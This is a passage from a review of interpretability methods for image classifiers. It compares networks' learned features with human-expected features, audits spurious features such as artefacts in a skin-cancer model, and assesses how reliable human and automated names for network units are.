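| Spurious concept | ResNet | MIT67 | 0.509 | 0.616 | 21% |
| Spurious concept | DenseNet | PLACES | 0.480 | 0.787 | 64% |
| Spurious concept | DenseNet | MIT67 | 0.402 | 0.620 | 54% |
| Missed concept | ResNet | PLACES | 0.589 | 0.604 | 3% |
| Missed concept | ResNet | MIT67 | 0.422 | 0.522 | 24% |
| Missed concept | DenseNet | PLACES | 0.597 | 0.624 | 5% |
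| Missed concept | DenseNet | MIT67 | 0.340 | 0.480 | 41% |

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues report a 31% improvement in F1, which is the average of these eight gains. Their results contradict their claim that Scalpel-HS did best on every metric in every setting. For missed concepts with ResNet on PLACES, UUB had a recall of 0.634, compared with 0.525 for Scalpel-HS. With ResNet on MIT67, a simple method that picks the photographs least similar to the training data had slightly higher precision than Scalpel-HS, at 0.663 compared with 0.653. This second exception may be the result of a copying error, because the same three figures for the simple method also appear under spurious concepts with DenseNet.

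The small gains for missed concepts on PLACES are disappointing, because a list of expected features should help most with features that a network has missed. In a separate comparison, adding the SHOULD-KNOW task to the REALLY-KNOWS task raised precision and recall by about 5% each. This probably understates the value of expected features, because workers in the REALLY-KNOWS task also rated relevance, so they were already comparing the network's features with their own expectations even without a separate list.

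Detection also varied a lot between the planted biases. With ResNet on PLACES, Scalpel-HS found all 98 living rooms that the network had misclassified because of the missing sofas, without a false alarm. It did badly on three others:

| Planted bias | Found on PLACES | Found on MIT67 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair as a spurious sign of a conference room | 1 of 9 | 0 of 13 |
| "Woman at table" missed in conference rooms | 4 of 16 | about 11 of 207 |
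| "Boy wearing shirt" missed in kindergartens | 7 of 47 | about 32 of 66 |

The chair caused so few errors that the network may hardly have learned the bias, but that can't explain the 207 conference rooms. Only two of the planted concepts, "woman at table" and "boy wearing shirt", are relations instead of single objects. A worker who writes "woman" and "table" separately has not quite named the relation.

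Scalpel-HS found over 60% of the errors on PLACES and 42% of those on MIT67 by labelling 300 photographs, or two to three errors for every labelled photograph. The PLACES test set probably had about 10,000 photographs. The paper gives its size as 1,000, but also reports 1,115 errors from spurious concepts alone and describes 300 photographs as 3% of the set.

Scalpel-HS also explained some errors that nobody had planted. For example, it attributed the mislabelling of a hospital room as "bathroom" to the sink and the counter. This explanation is plausible, but such errors have no known answer to check it against.

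### Scoring the overlap between two lists

Scalpel-HS reports individual mismatches. An auditor who wants a single figure for feature alignment could treat the lists as sets. Let $E$ be the expected concepts and $U$ the ones the network uses. Three ratios are useful:

$$\frac{|E\cap U|}{|U|},\qquad \frac{|E\cap U|}{|E|},\qquad \frac{|E\cap U|}{|E\cup U|}$$

They give the share of used concepts that people expected, the share of expected concepts that the network uses, and the overall overlap.

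Suppose people expect a kitchen classifier to use the oven, fridge, sink and counter, but it actually uses the counter, a chair and the ceiling. The two lists contain six different concepts and share one, so the overlap is 1/6, or 0.17. The table shows what happens if only the wording changes.

| Wording | Used concepts that are expected | Expected concepts that are used | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
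| As above | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.17 |
| One list has "worktop" instead of "counter" | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| "Chair" becomes "seat", "chair back" and "chair legs" | 1 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.13 |
| "Kitchen fittings" replaces all four expected concepts and the counter | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.33 |

The network is the same in every row. A single unmatched synonym brings the score to zero, and one broad category makes the network appear to use every expected feature. Someone comparing two networks would therefore have to merge synonyms and choose a level of detail before looking at the results.

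The ratios also ignore how much each concept matters. If the counter had a typicality score of 0.8 and the chair and ceiling 0.1 each, the counter would be the only expected concept of the three but would account for 80% of the total typicality. Even a weighted score doesn't identify which features are mismatched. This matters because an auditor would worry more about a skin-cancer model that relies on rulers than about one that relies on the colour of the surrounding skin.

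### Comparing regions

People can avoid the vocabulary problem by marking the expected features in the photograph. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) uses the same three ratios, but with pixels instead of concepts. $E$ is a region people marked, usually a box around the object, and $U$ is the brightest part of the saliency map.

By combining the ratios with whether the prediction was correct, they identified eight patterns. These are their examples from ImageNet:

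| Map compared with the marked region | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | Trailer truck, recognised by almost the whole truck | Moped labelled "motor scooter" |
| Only a part of it | Tractor, recognised by a tyre | Shopping cart with two dogs in it, labelled "whippet" because of their faces |
| The region and its surroundings | Streetcar, recognised together with its tracks | Trailer truck beside a field, labelled "harvester" |
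| Mostly elsewhere | Snowmobile, recognised by a helmet | Moped in front of a church, labelled "church" |

The snowmobile prediction is an implicit failure if the network depends on the helmet. To look for other such failures, an auditor could sort thousands of correct predictions by how much the learned features overlap with the expected ones, and start with the lowest overlap.

But a box, like CRAYON's question about birds, doesn't specify which part of the object people expect the network to use. The scores also depend on the rule for turning a heat map into a region, such as keeping all pixels more than one standard deviation above the average. Maps with large connected regions tend to score higher than speckled ones, so Boggust and colleagues advise against comparing scores from different saliency methods.

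### ClickMe and the neural harmonizer

The game ClickMe collects regions that are more detailed than a box. A player marks the parts of a photograph that seem most important for recognising the object, and a VGG16 network guesses the object from those parts alone. In an earlier game, Clicktionary, another person did the guessing. Averaging over players gives a map of how likely people are to select each pixel. ClickMe has produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs and Clicktionary for 200.

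Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the ClickMe maps with gradient maps from 84 networks. For each photograph, they computed the rank correlation between the two maps. The maps from two halves of the players had a correlation of 0.66 with each other. Fel and colleagues divided each network's score by this figure, so 100% means that a network's maps match people's maps as well as people's maps match each other.

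The best-aligned network reached 38%. The most accurate one, ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of photographs correctly but reached only 22% alignment, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Among the better networks, alignment tended to fall as accuracy rose, and the pattern was similar with the Clicktionary maps. People mostly chose animals' faces and the useful parts of objects, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks relied more on the surroundings.

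As a control, Fel and colleagues averaged all the ClickMe maps into one, which is brightest in the centre, and compared it with the map for each photograph. Only half of the networks matched the individual maps better than this average, which contains no information specific to any photograph. A low ClickMe score may partly reflect noisy gradients as well as the network itself. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist images altered to fool them. Gradient maps highlighted the labelled object significantly better for the resistant networks, but GradCAM and methods that cover parts of the image showed no significant difference.

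Fel and colleagues also used the ClickMe maps for training, with a method they call the neural harmonizer. It adds a penalty for differences between the network's gradient map $g(x)$ and the people's map $\phi$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\|\,z\big(P_i(g(x))\big)^{+} - z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^{+}\Big\|_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2\sum_j \theta_j^2$$

$P_i$ produces increasingly blurred and shrunken copies of a map, so that the two maps have to match in outline as well as in detail. $z$ rescales each copy to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign keeps only values above the average. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, and the last term penalizes large values of the network's settings $\theta_j$.

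For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, this training raised alignment from 28.7% to 72.6% and ImageNet accuracy by 4%. The rise in alignment is not surprising, because the training directly rewards a better match between the maps. A network might in principle learn to produce more human-looking gradients without changing what it relies on.

A separate experiment suggests that harmonization changed more than the maps. In it, 199 people and the networks judged whether photographs contained an animal when only some of the most important pixels were visible. The people saw each photograph briefly and had about half a second to decide. As more pixels became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose more like people's than the ordinary transformer's did, although it had not been trained on this task.

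These results fit Tocchetti and colleagues' assumption that more human-like features make a model more robust, but they don't test it, because Fel and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs like those used in training, not under new conditions.

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related method that rewards relevance inside regions marked for individual concepts and penalises it everywhere else, while keeping the network's outputs close to what they were before. Such training would also suppress a useful feature that nobody had marked.

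### Searching inside the network

A match between regions still doesn't show what the network detected there. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) instead compares expected features with the network's individual units.

For each unit $k$, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most and crops them to the relevant part. It uses a version of CLIP, a network trained on images and text, to turn each crop into a vector (a list of numbers), and averages these into a single vector $\vartheta_k$. CLIP can also turn a phrase such as "curved horns" into a vector of the same kind, so the auditor can compare the phrase with the unit by measuring how similar their vectors are.

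The auditor writes one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts. The unit's score for the valid list is

$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{v \in V_{\text{valid}}} \big\{ s(v,\vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_{\varnothing},\vartheta_k) \big\}$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between two vectors, and $\vartheta_{\varnothing}$ is the vector for an empty description. A positive score means that at least one valid concept fits the unit better than the empty description does. The score for the spurious list works the same way. A separate calculation estimates how much each unit contributes to a class, so the auditor can ignore units that contribute little.

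Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the ImageNet class "ox" in a ResNet50 network. Some important units matched valid concepts, such as curved horns. Others matched palm trees, carts and Indian people, because the training photographs often show farmers ploughing with oxen. The researchers had found some of these spurious concepts, which TCAV would not have revealed, by inspecting units that fitted none of their labels, and had then added them to the spurious list.

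They then used generated pictures without an ox to check whether the spurious features affected predictions. When a picture contained only one of a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person, the network's score for "ox" was nearly always lower than for real photographs of oxen. When it contained all three, "ox" was among the network's top five predictions more than half the time, so testing each feature separately would have made the problem look minor.

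In each of 26 more ImageNet classes audited, some relevant units matched no valid concept. The network used snow as evidence for "shovel", children for "screwdriver" and people with dark skin for "steel drum".

### An audit of a skin-cancer model

In their other audit, Dreyer and colleagues examined a VGG-16 network that separates melanomas from other skin conditions. They based the valid concepts on dermatologists' ABCDE rule and included "asymmetric lesion", "ragged border" and "blue-white veil". For E (evolution), they used "crusty surface". They took the spurious concepts, such as rulers, plasters, reddish skin and hairs, from earlier studies.

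The network had units for valid signs such as the blue-white veil and irregular streaks. But reddish skin and blue plasters contributed strongly to the prediction that a mole was not a melanoma, even though a doctor would not want a plaster to count as evidence that a mole is harmless. Rulers contributed slightly more to the prediction "melanoma" than to the opposite one.

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. In one, they deleted 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer because these matched spurious concepts. In the other, they removed training photographs with artefacts and retrained the network with artefacts pasted onto photographs at random, so that artefacts no longer predicted the label. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean photographs, and for melanomas it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

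However, deleting the units hardly reduced the network's sensitivity to artefacts. When the researchers gave photographs a reddish tint, the pruned network's accuracy on moles that were not melanomas still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining made a large difference. The audit had correctly identified the kind of artefact that mattered, but the network evidently also detected it through other units. An auditor who checked only the remaining units' labels would have thought the problem was solved.

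The direction of the effect is also odd, because if reddish skin is evidence against melanoma, a red tint should make the network more likely to recognise harmless moles. The tint may have changed the colour of the moles themselves, or the contribution scores may not capture how the network uses redness.

### When the expectations are wrong

All these comparisons use people's expectations as the standard, but a feature can be unexpected and still valid. Boggust and colleagues had a dermatologist examine a melanoma classifier. In some correctly classified photographs, the map covered both the mole and the skin around it, which scored as a partial mismatch. The dermatologist found these photographs especially interesting because cancer cells can extend beyond the mole's visible edge, and wondered whether the model had picked up subtle changes that doctors miss.

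In other photographs, the same model relied on distant patches of skin or on artefacts that appeared only with harmless moles. The dermatologist accepted a few of these but said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many there were. An overlap score alone would not have distinguished the interesting mismatches from the damaging ones.

Nourelahi and colleagues similarly point out that two standard tests of saliency maps count a map as good if it highlights the labelled object, which assumes that the useful information is on the object. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a map that correctly highlights the tracks will fail. Across the 12 networks they compared, the most accurate networks did not produce the maps that best highlighted the object.

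This doesn't show that the accurate networks had found valid features outside the object. Fel and colleagues consider two explanations for the trade-off they found between accuracy and alignment. The networks may have surpassed people at the task, or they may exploit accidental patterns in ImageNet that would help only with ImageNet's test photographs. The researchers consider the second explanation at least as likely, partly because ImageNet has many wrong labels.

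An expected feature can also be unnecessary. A network that recognises kitchens by the oven and counter does not need the sink, even if everyone lists it. Boggust and colleagues note that people may need only a dog's face to recognise a dog, but may need to see the ice rink to tell that a black disc is a hockey puck. The SHOULD-KNOW task partly avoids this problem by asking workers for the smallest set of features sufficient to recognise a room, but a room can have several such sets and each worker gives only one.

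A mismatch between learned and expected features is best treated as a reason to run a test. If an auditor suspects that a model relies on the sky to recognize ambulances, they can collect or generate images of ambulances at night and see whether accuracy falls. If it doesn't, the sky was harmless. Comparing the features can also reveal errors in the list of expected ones. When a researcher used the Shared Interest scores on a model that rates beer reviews, some of the mismatches came from mistakes in the human annotations, which the researcher had not noticed in earlier work with the same data.

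However, a feature can be objectionable even if it makes a network more accurate. If dark skin helped a network to recognise steel drums in all available photographs, there would still be good reasons to object to its use. In such cases, the list of expected features is a requirement that the model has to meet, however well it scores on new photographs.

### Automating the comparison

Tocchetti and colleagues hoped that software would eventually do some of the reasoning about mismatches. Several 2026 papers automate parts of this reasoning, and some don't use lists of expected features.

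*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a method that maps which concepts inside a vision transformer depend on which others. The method labels a concept spurious if the network relies on it for a class but the two rarely appear together, such as graffiti for freight cars or a bird feeder for hummingbirds. A concept that often appears with the class is labeled causal if the network relies on it and uninformative if it doesn't. This works only if the photographs are free of the bias. If every Gila woodpecker in them sits on a cactus, as in the bird-debugging experiment, the method would label the cactus causal.

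*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses the network's errors instead. If a network relies on a spurious feature, it should tend to miss members of a class that lack the feature and wrongly accept outsiders that have it. The researchers tested their bias score on a collection of digits with planted colours. In biased networks, concepts that scored above about 0.7 corresponded to the planted bias on average, and in unbiased networks no concept scored that high. The evidence was weaker when the test photographs had the same bias as the training data, because these errors were then rare. Implicit failures would be the hardest to detect this way.

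The closest work to automated reasoning is by Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They look for combinations of concepts that are enough to produce a prediction, or whose removal changes it. Let $z$ be the network's activations for a photograph, $C$ a vocabulary of concepts, and $g$ the part of the network that turns the activations into a label $k$. A program can erase any set of concepts from $z$. A set $X$ is sufficient, or "abductive", if the label stays the same when the program erases everything else:

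$$g\big(\text{erase}(z,\; C \setminus X)\big) = k$$

It is "contrastive" if erasing $X$ alone changes the label:

$$g\big(\text{erase}(z,\; X)\big) \neq k$$

In both cases, Canizales and colleagues keep only minimal sets, from which no concept can be dropped. For the misread kitchen, erasing the chair or the ceiling alone might change nothing, while erasing both removes the label "conference room". TCAV and typicality scores for single concepts could not show this joint effect.

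With 300 concepts there are $2^{300}$ possible sets, so the program can't try them all. To make each check quick, it also assumes that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original prediction. Canizales and colleagues present evidence that this assumption is reasonable for their networks, but it need not hold in general. In SECA's results, stripes without a flashing light were typical of vans, so restoring the light could change the prediction from "van" to "ambulance".

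The experiments tested five networks on everyday objects and satellite pictures. The program often found hundreds of sets of concepts per photograph, but ten or fewer sets usually covered all the photographs that a network had classified in the same way. Sets of one or two concepts, which are easy to read, covered the most photographs.

Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, labeled every concept as relevant or irrelevant to the class. An explanation counted as fully plausible if the concepts present in the picture were relevant and the concepts it counted as absent were irrelevant. Most explanations leaned towards plausible, but a considerable share mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts.

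Some of the irrelevant concepts are hard to believe. One network's explanation for "ship" combined boat, wreck and sea with sausage, and another gave "fairy" as sufficient for a field of crops. The networks may respond to something that resembles these words in CLIP's vocabulary, or the translation between the network and CLIP may be poor. Canizales and colleagues suspect a poor translation for their VGG networks, which had the least plausible explanations.

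The program can thus find combinations that matter and sort them by whether a language model labels them sensible. It doesn't determine whether a mismatch will cause errors where the network will be used. Canizales and colleagues give water in pictures of ships as an example of a spurious feature. Relying on water may do no harm in a network that monitors a harbour, but it would be a serious fault in one that has to find ships in a dry dock. The program has no information about the network's purpose, so a person still has to decide whether the mismatch is a problem.

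## How reliable the names are, from crowds and from machines

When an explanation gives "fairy" as the reason for labelling a field of crops, anyone can see that something is wrong. A wrong name that sounds sensible is more dangerous. If the auditor's list of expected features includes "flashing light" but the unit given that name responds to any bright spot, the two will appear to match and nobody will look further.

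Checking a name involves asking whether different people agree on which pictures show the concept, whether the unit responds when the concept is present, and whether it responds only then. Many tests answer only part of the last question.

### Names that fit the strongest examples

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a unit that responds to pets. The test set has six photographs, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Only the dogs and the cat activate the unit.

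| Name | Activating pictures that show the concept | Pictures of the concept that activate the unit | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

Now suppose that dogs activate the unit more strongly than cats, and a researcher shows people only the two strongest pictures and asks whether a name fits. "Dog", "pet" and "animal" all fit both pictures. But "dog" is too narrow, because the unit also responds to the cat, and "animal" is too broad, because half of the animals don't activate it. Adding the third picture, the cat, would show that "dog" is too narrow. To rule out "animal", people have to see pictures of animals that don't activate the unit.

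Crowd tests of names have mostly shown people only the images that activate a unit most strongly. For example, the Mechanical Turk workers who accepted 71% of Network Dissection's names for one layer saw only each unit's most active regions. Comparing figures between papers also requires care, because some papers call the measure in the table's first column "recall" and others call it "precision".

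*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests 18 measures of how well a name fits. The researchers randomly removed half of a concept's labels, which makes the name too narrow, or added as many wrong labels as there were right ones, which makes it too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five reliably did, including correlation and the intersection over union that Network Dissection uses. The others mostly failed on rare concepts. For instance, if a concept appears in one of 1,000 pictures, a name that fits no picture is still 99.9% accurate.

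The researchers also tested which measures rank right names above wrong ones, using units whose function they knew, such as the output units of a classifier. Correlation did best, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1. The share of activating pictures that show the concept scored 0.67.

### Agreement between raters and the cost of asking them

Write $a_i$ for a unit's activation on picture $i$ and $c_i$ for the probability that the picture shows the concept. With means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ over $N$ pictures, the correlation is

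$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Checking a name requires a judgement on every picture, which is expensive. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate that checking one name for one unit on 50,000 ImageNet photographs costs about $600.

The workers also make mistakes. In a trial with ten units, the researchers compared workers' answers with the ImageNet labels and estimated an error rate of about 23%. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), measured 13% on five units with clear concepts such as "lizard". A typical ImageNet class has 50 photographs among the 50,000. A worker with a 23% error rate on photographs both inside and outside the class would recognise about 38 of the 50 and wrongly mark about 11,500 others.

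Agreement between workers was low too. *Beyond Top Activations* reports it as Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.40 in the trial, and 0.27 and 0.19 for the two networks in the main study. Three of the authors reached 0.77 when they rated photographs for the ten trial units, so careful raters can agree on these concepts. In SECA, too, the crowd's concepts often differed from the researchers'.

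Some of the disagreement comes from the names. For example, one program sometimes returned the name "Undetermined Selectivity," which nobody can check against a photograph.

One of the two techniques the researchers used to reduce the cost was to choose the photographs more carefully. The image-and-text network SigLIP estimated which photographs show the concept, and a program mostly picked those likely to contribute most to the correlation. It then gave less weight to photographs that had been more likely to be picked, so that the choice didn't distort the result.

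Second, they combined the answers using Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote. Suppose a concept appears in 5% of photographs and workers are wrong 23% of the time. If three workers all say that it is present, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.77^3\times 0.05}{0.77^3\times 0.05 + 0.23^3\times 0.95}\approx 0.66$$

If two say yes and one says no, the probability is only 0.15, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. The researchers could also replace the 5% with SigLIP's estimate for each photograph.

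With 180 photographs and three workers per photograph, checking a name cost $2.16. A study of 1,000 names cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000. The researchers expected the estimated correlations to be off by 20 to 25% on average. That is accurate enough to compare methods over a hundred units, but an auditor who cares about one unit would want more ratings.

### Error margins for a scene classifier

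*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) measures how often a unit responds when the concept is present and how often it responds when the concept is absent. The researchers had used concept induction to name the 64 units in the last hidden layer of a network that recognises scenes. This method uses logical reasoning to find a fitting description among about two million classes taken from Wikipedia. The researchers then collected pictures for each name from Google Images and counted how many activated the unit.

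| Name | Pictures of the concept that activate the unit | Other pictures that activate it at all | Above 20% of its maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Skyscraper, one unit | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Skyscraper, three units together | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

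The unit named "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a main road) activates for nearly every picture of one, but also for 85% of the pictures without one. Testing the name only on pictures of central reservations would make it look excellent. Counting only strong activations, or requiring several units to respond at once, removes most of the false alarms. However, the first column counts any activation, however weak, so a stricter threshold may also miss many real central reservations.

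The researchers call the percentages for other pictures "error margins" and interpret them as the chance that a detection is wrong. On this reading, if the buffet unit exceeds 20% of its maximum, the network has detected a buffet and is wrong at most 12.4% of the time. But the chance of a wrong detection also depends on how common buffets are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures show a buffet and all 10 activate the unit above the threshold. About 123 of the other 990 will too, so more than 90% of the detections will be wrong.

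The researchers checked the margins on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes, after Mechanical Turk workers had added missing labels. At the 20% threshold, the figure for central reservations fell from 58.0% to 34.3%, but the figure for buffets rose from 12.4% to 25.8%. The new figures were significantly lower in 13 of 33 tests at the lowest threshold and 23 of 33 at the highest. The researchers then pooled the names that had passed and found lower figures overall, which is unsurprising after that selection. The margins held for some names, and an auditor would have to recheck them on pictures like those the network will receive.

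### How the choice of concept dataset changes the name

A program that picks names from labelled pictures can only find concepts that appear in them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters by explaining the same scene classifier once with ADE20K and once with Pascal, which has more animals. Both datasets are part of Broden, the collection behind Network Dissection.

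Of the 123 units named with both ADE20K and Pascal, 60 got very different names. One was named "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal, and another was named "washer" with one dataset and "bicycle" with the other. Explanations of whole classes changed too. For the class "hockey arena", a simple model based on ADE20K gave "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" as the main concepts, while one based on Pascal gave "plaything" and "road".

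TCAV had the same problem. The researchers computed vectors for 32 concepts, once from ADE20K and once from Pascal. The vectors detected their concepts well, but the two vectors for the same concept pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. One likely reason is that the datasets contain different things. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures but 0.5% of ADE20K's. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using pictures similar to the network's training data, although few such collections have concept labels.

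They also question explanations whose concepts are harder to recognise than the class itself. One explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door". All five were harder to learn than "bathroom" for a simple classifier built on another network's features. If a network recognises bathrooms more easily than toilets, it is unlikely to recognise bathrooms mainly by detecting toilets first, though it may still use toilets when they are easy to see.

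The number of concepts also matters. In one study, 125 Mechanical Turk workers saw a photograph and marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts it showed. Their answers determined the scores of four possible classes.

| Explanation | Present concepts that people recognised | Accuracy of the resulting prediction | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
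| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| 10 example pictures | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The researchers had chosen photographs for which correct labels always led to the network's answer, so all the wrong predictions, more than a third of the total, came from mistakes in marking the concepts. Given a choice between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 is the upper limit. That seems a reasonable guideline, but it is based on participants' preferences, the time they took and how well they recognised the concepts, because the accuracy of their predictions hardly changed between 8 and 32.

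### From fixed lists to open vocabularies

In 2021, SECA's developers judged automatic labelling too coarse to replace people. Networks trained on images and text have since made automatic labelling much more flexible. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) uses CLIP to match the pictures that activate a unit with words from a long list, so nobody has to label the pictures. In MAIA (2024), a language model can look at the pictures that activate a unit most strongly, generate new ones and edit existing ones before describing the unit.

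MAIA works more like a researcher, but it is slow and expensive. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, naming the 2,048 units in one layer takes about five minutes with CLIP-Dissect and about 255 hours with MAIA. Naming 100 units with MAIA cost $65 for one network and $116 for another.

The main crowd study in *Beyond Top Activations* compared five automatic methods on 100 units from each of two ImageNet classifiers. These are the average correlations:

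| Method | How it finds a name | Crowd ratings alone | Crowd ratings with SigLIP's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to the unit's whole range of activations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches activating pictures with words | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | Picks the dataset label that best predicts activation | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Captions activating crops and summarises the captions | 0.085 | 0.104 |
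| MAIA | Lets a language model run experiments | 0.072 | 0.112 |

Even the best names only weakly predict when a unit responds. Many units are hard to name with a single concept, including one that responds to both trains and invertebrates. Others are much clearer, and one that seems to respond only to mountain goats had a correlation above 0.5. Using a weighted list of concepts instead of a single one raised Linear Explanations' correlation in an automatic test from 0.24 to 0.38 for one of the networks.

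Oikarinen and colleagues think the language-model methods did badly because they rely mainly on the strongest examples and produce names that are too specific. MAIA did find the best name for some units, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature". In the study, MAIA used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current model might do considerably better.

The lead of Linear Explanations also depends partly on the scoring. The method learned its names from SigLIP, and including SigLIP's estimates in the scoring raised its score more than any other method's. With crowd ratings alone, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant. A model that helps to grade names may give higher scores to names from a similar model. The same concern applies to *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, where a version of CLIP scored the descriptions that people wrote.

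Training on human descriptions doesn't guarantee good names either. MILAN, which was trained on crowd workers' sentences, came last of eight methods on both networks in an automatic comparison, though it wasn't designed for the units of one of them.

### Comparing machine labels with human ones

In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) replaced human outlines of concepts with machine-made ones. The user writes a list of concepts, and a program marks where each appears in the pictures. A search then finds the combination of up to three concepts, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, that best overlaps with the unit's active regions. A unit might get the name "(cat AND white) OR dog".

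One hundred participants rated explanations from 1 to 5 on how many of the concepts appeared in the active regions (alignment), had the right level of detail (precision) and helped with the network's task (relevance). The explanations included some built from human annotations and some produced by a program limited to a fixed list.

| Network | Source of the outlines | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
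|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | People | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes | Program with a fixed list | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes | Program with an open list | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds | People, on pictures of scenes | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds | Program with a fixed list | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds | Program with an open list | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

For the scene classifier, the open-list explanations did at least as well as the ones based on human outlines. This is fairly good evidence that machines can replace people in outlining ordinary objects. The bird results are weaker evidence about how well people label, because the researchers had no suitable human outlines for the bird photographs. They used pictures of rooms and streets instead, and the resulting explanations included "pool table" and "car".

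For the scene classifier, La Rosa and Gilpin also compared the concepts in the two sets of explanations. They divided each unit's activations into five ranges. In the lower ranges, the two sets shared between 82% and 91% of their concepts, but for the strongest activations they shared only 56%.

Some differences were plain errors, as when the program labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. More often, the two sources used different words or levels of detail for much the same thing. One unit, for example, was named "CD player" based on people's outlines and "video player" based on the program's. In other cases, neither list contained the pattern the pictures shared. Counting every difference as a machine error would therefore underestimate the program.

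### Counterexamples and generated pictures

Two systems from April 2026 go further than describing the images that activate a unit most strongly. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit that responds to cardboard boxes but can be named "cat" because cats often sit in the boxes. A unit for spiderwebs may similarly be named "spider".

For each picture $x^+$ that activates the unit strongly, their method finds a counterexample $x^-$, the most similar picture on which the unit's activation is below average. If $x^+$ shows a cat in a box, $x^-$ will probably show a cat without a box. A model that processes images and text receives both groups and describes what only the strongly activating pictures contain.

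To choose among the proposed names, the method adapts SemanticLens, the tool that Dreyer and colleagues used to audit the skin-cancer model. With $\phi(x)$ for CLIP's vector for a picture, scaled to length one, the method subtracts what the two pictures have in common:

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\big\langle \phi(x^+),\phi(x^-)\big\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

The term in angle brackets measures how similar the two pictures are. With $\gamma=0$, nothing changes, and with $\gamma=1$, the method removes everything in the direction of the counterexample. For the cat in the box, this leaves mostly "box". If the two concepts overlap, as "spider" and "spiderweb" may for CLIP, a large $\gamma$ can also remove part of the correct concept.

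Bouanani and colleagues report that their method gives more accurate and more specific names than earlier methods, including for a network that classifies skin lesions. They measured this using generated pictures and SigLIP instead of human ratings.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to improve a unit's name over ten rounds. In each round, the model proposes a new name based on which names have worked so far. An image generator then makes five pictures of the proposed concept, and the unit's average activation on them is the name's score. One unit was first named "pool table", but pictures of weightlifting activated it more. A last step tries to find a more general name, in this case "physical exercise".

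The main test measured how often a unit responded more strongly to a picture generated from its name than to a random picture. Guessing would score 0.5. For one ImageNet classifier, LINE scored 0.97, compared with 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.85 for Describe-and-Dissect. About a quarter of LINE's names were concepts missing from the predefined list.

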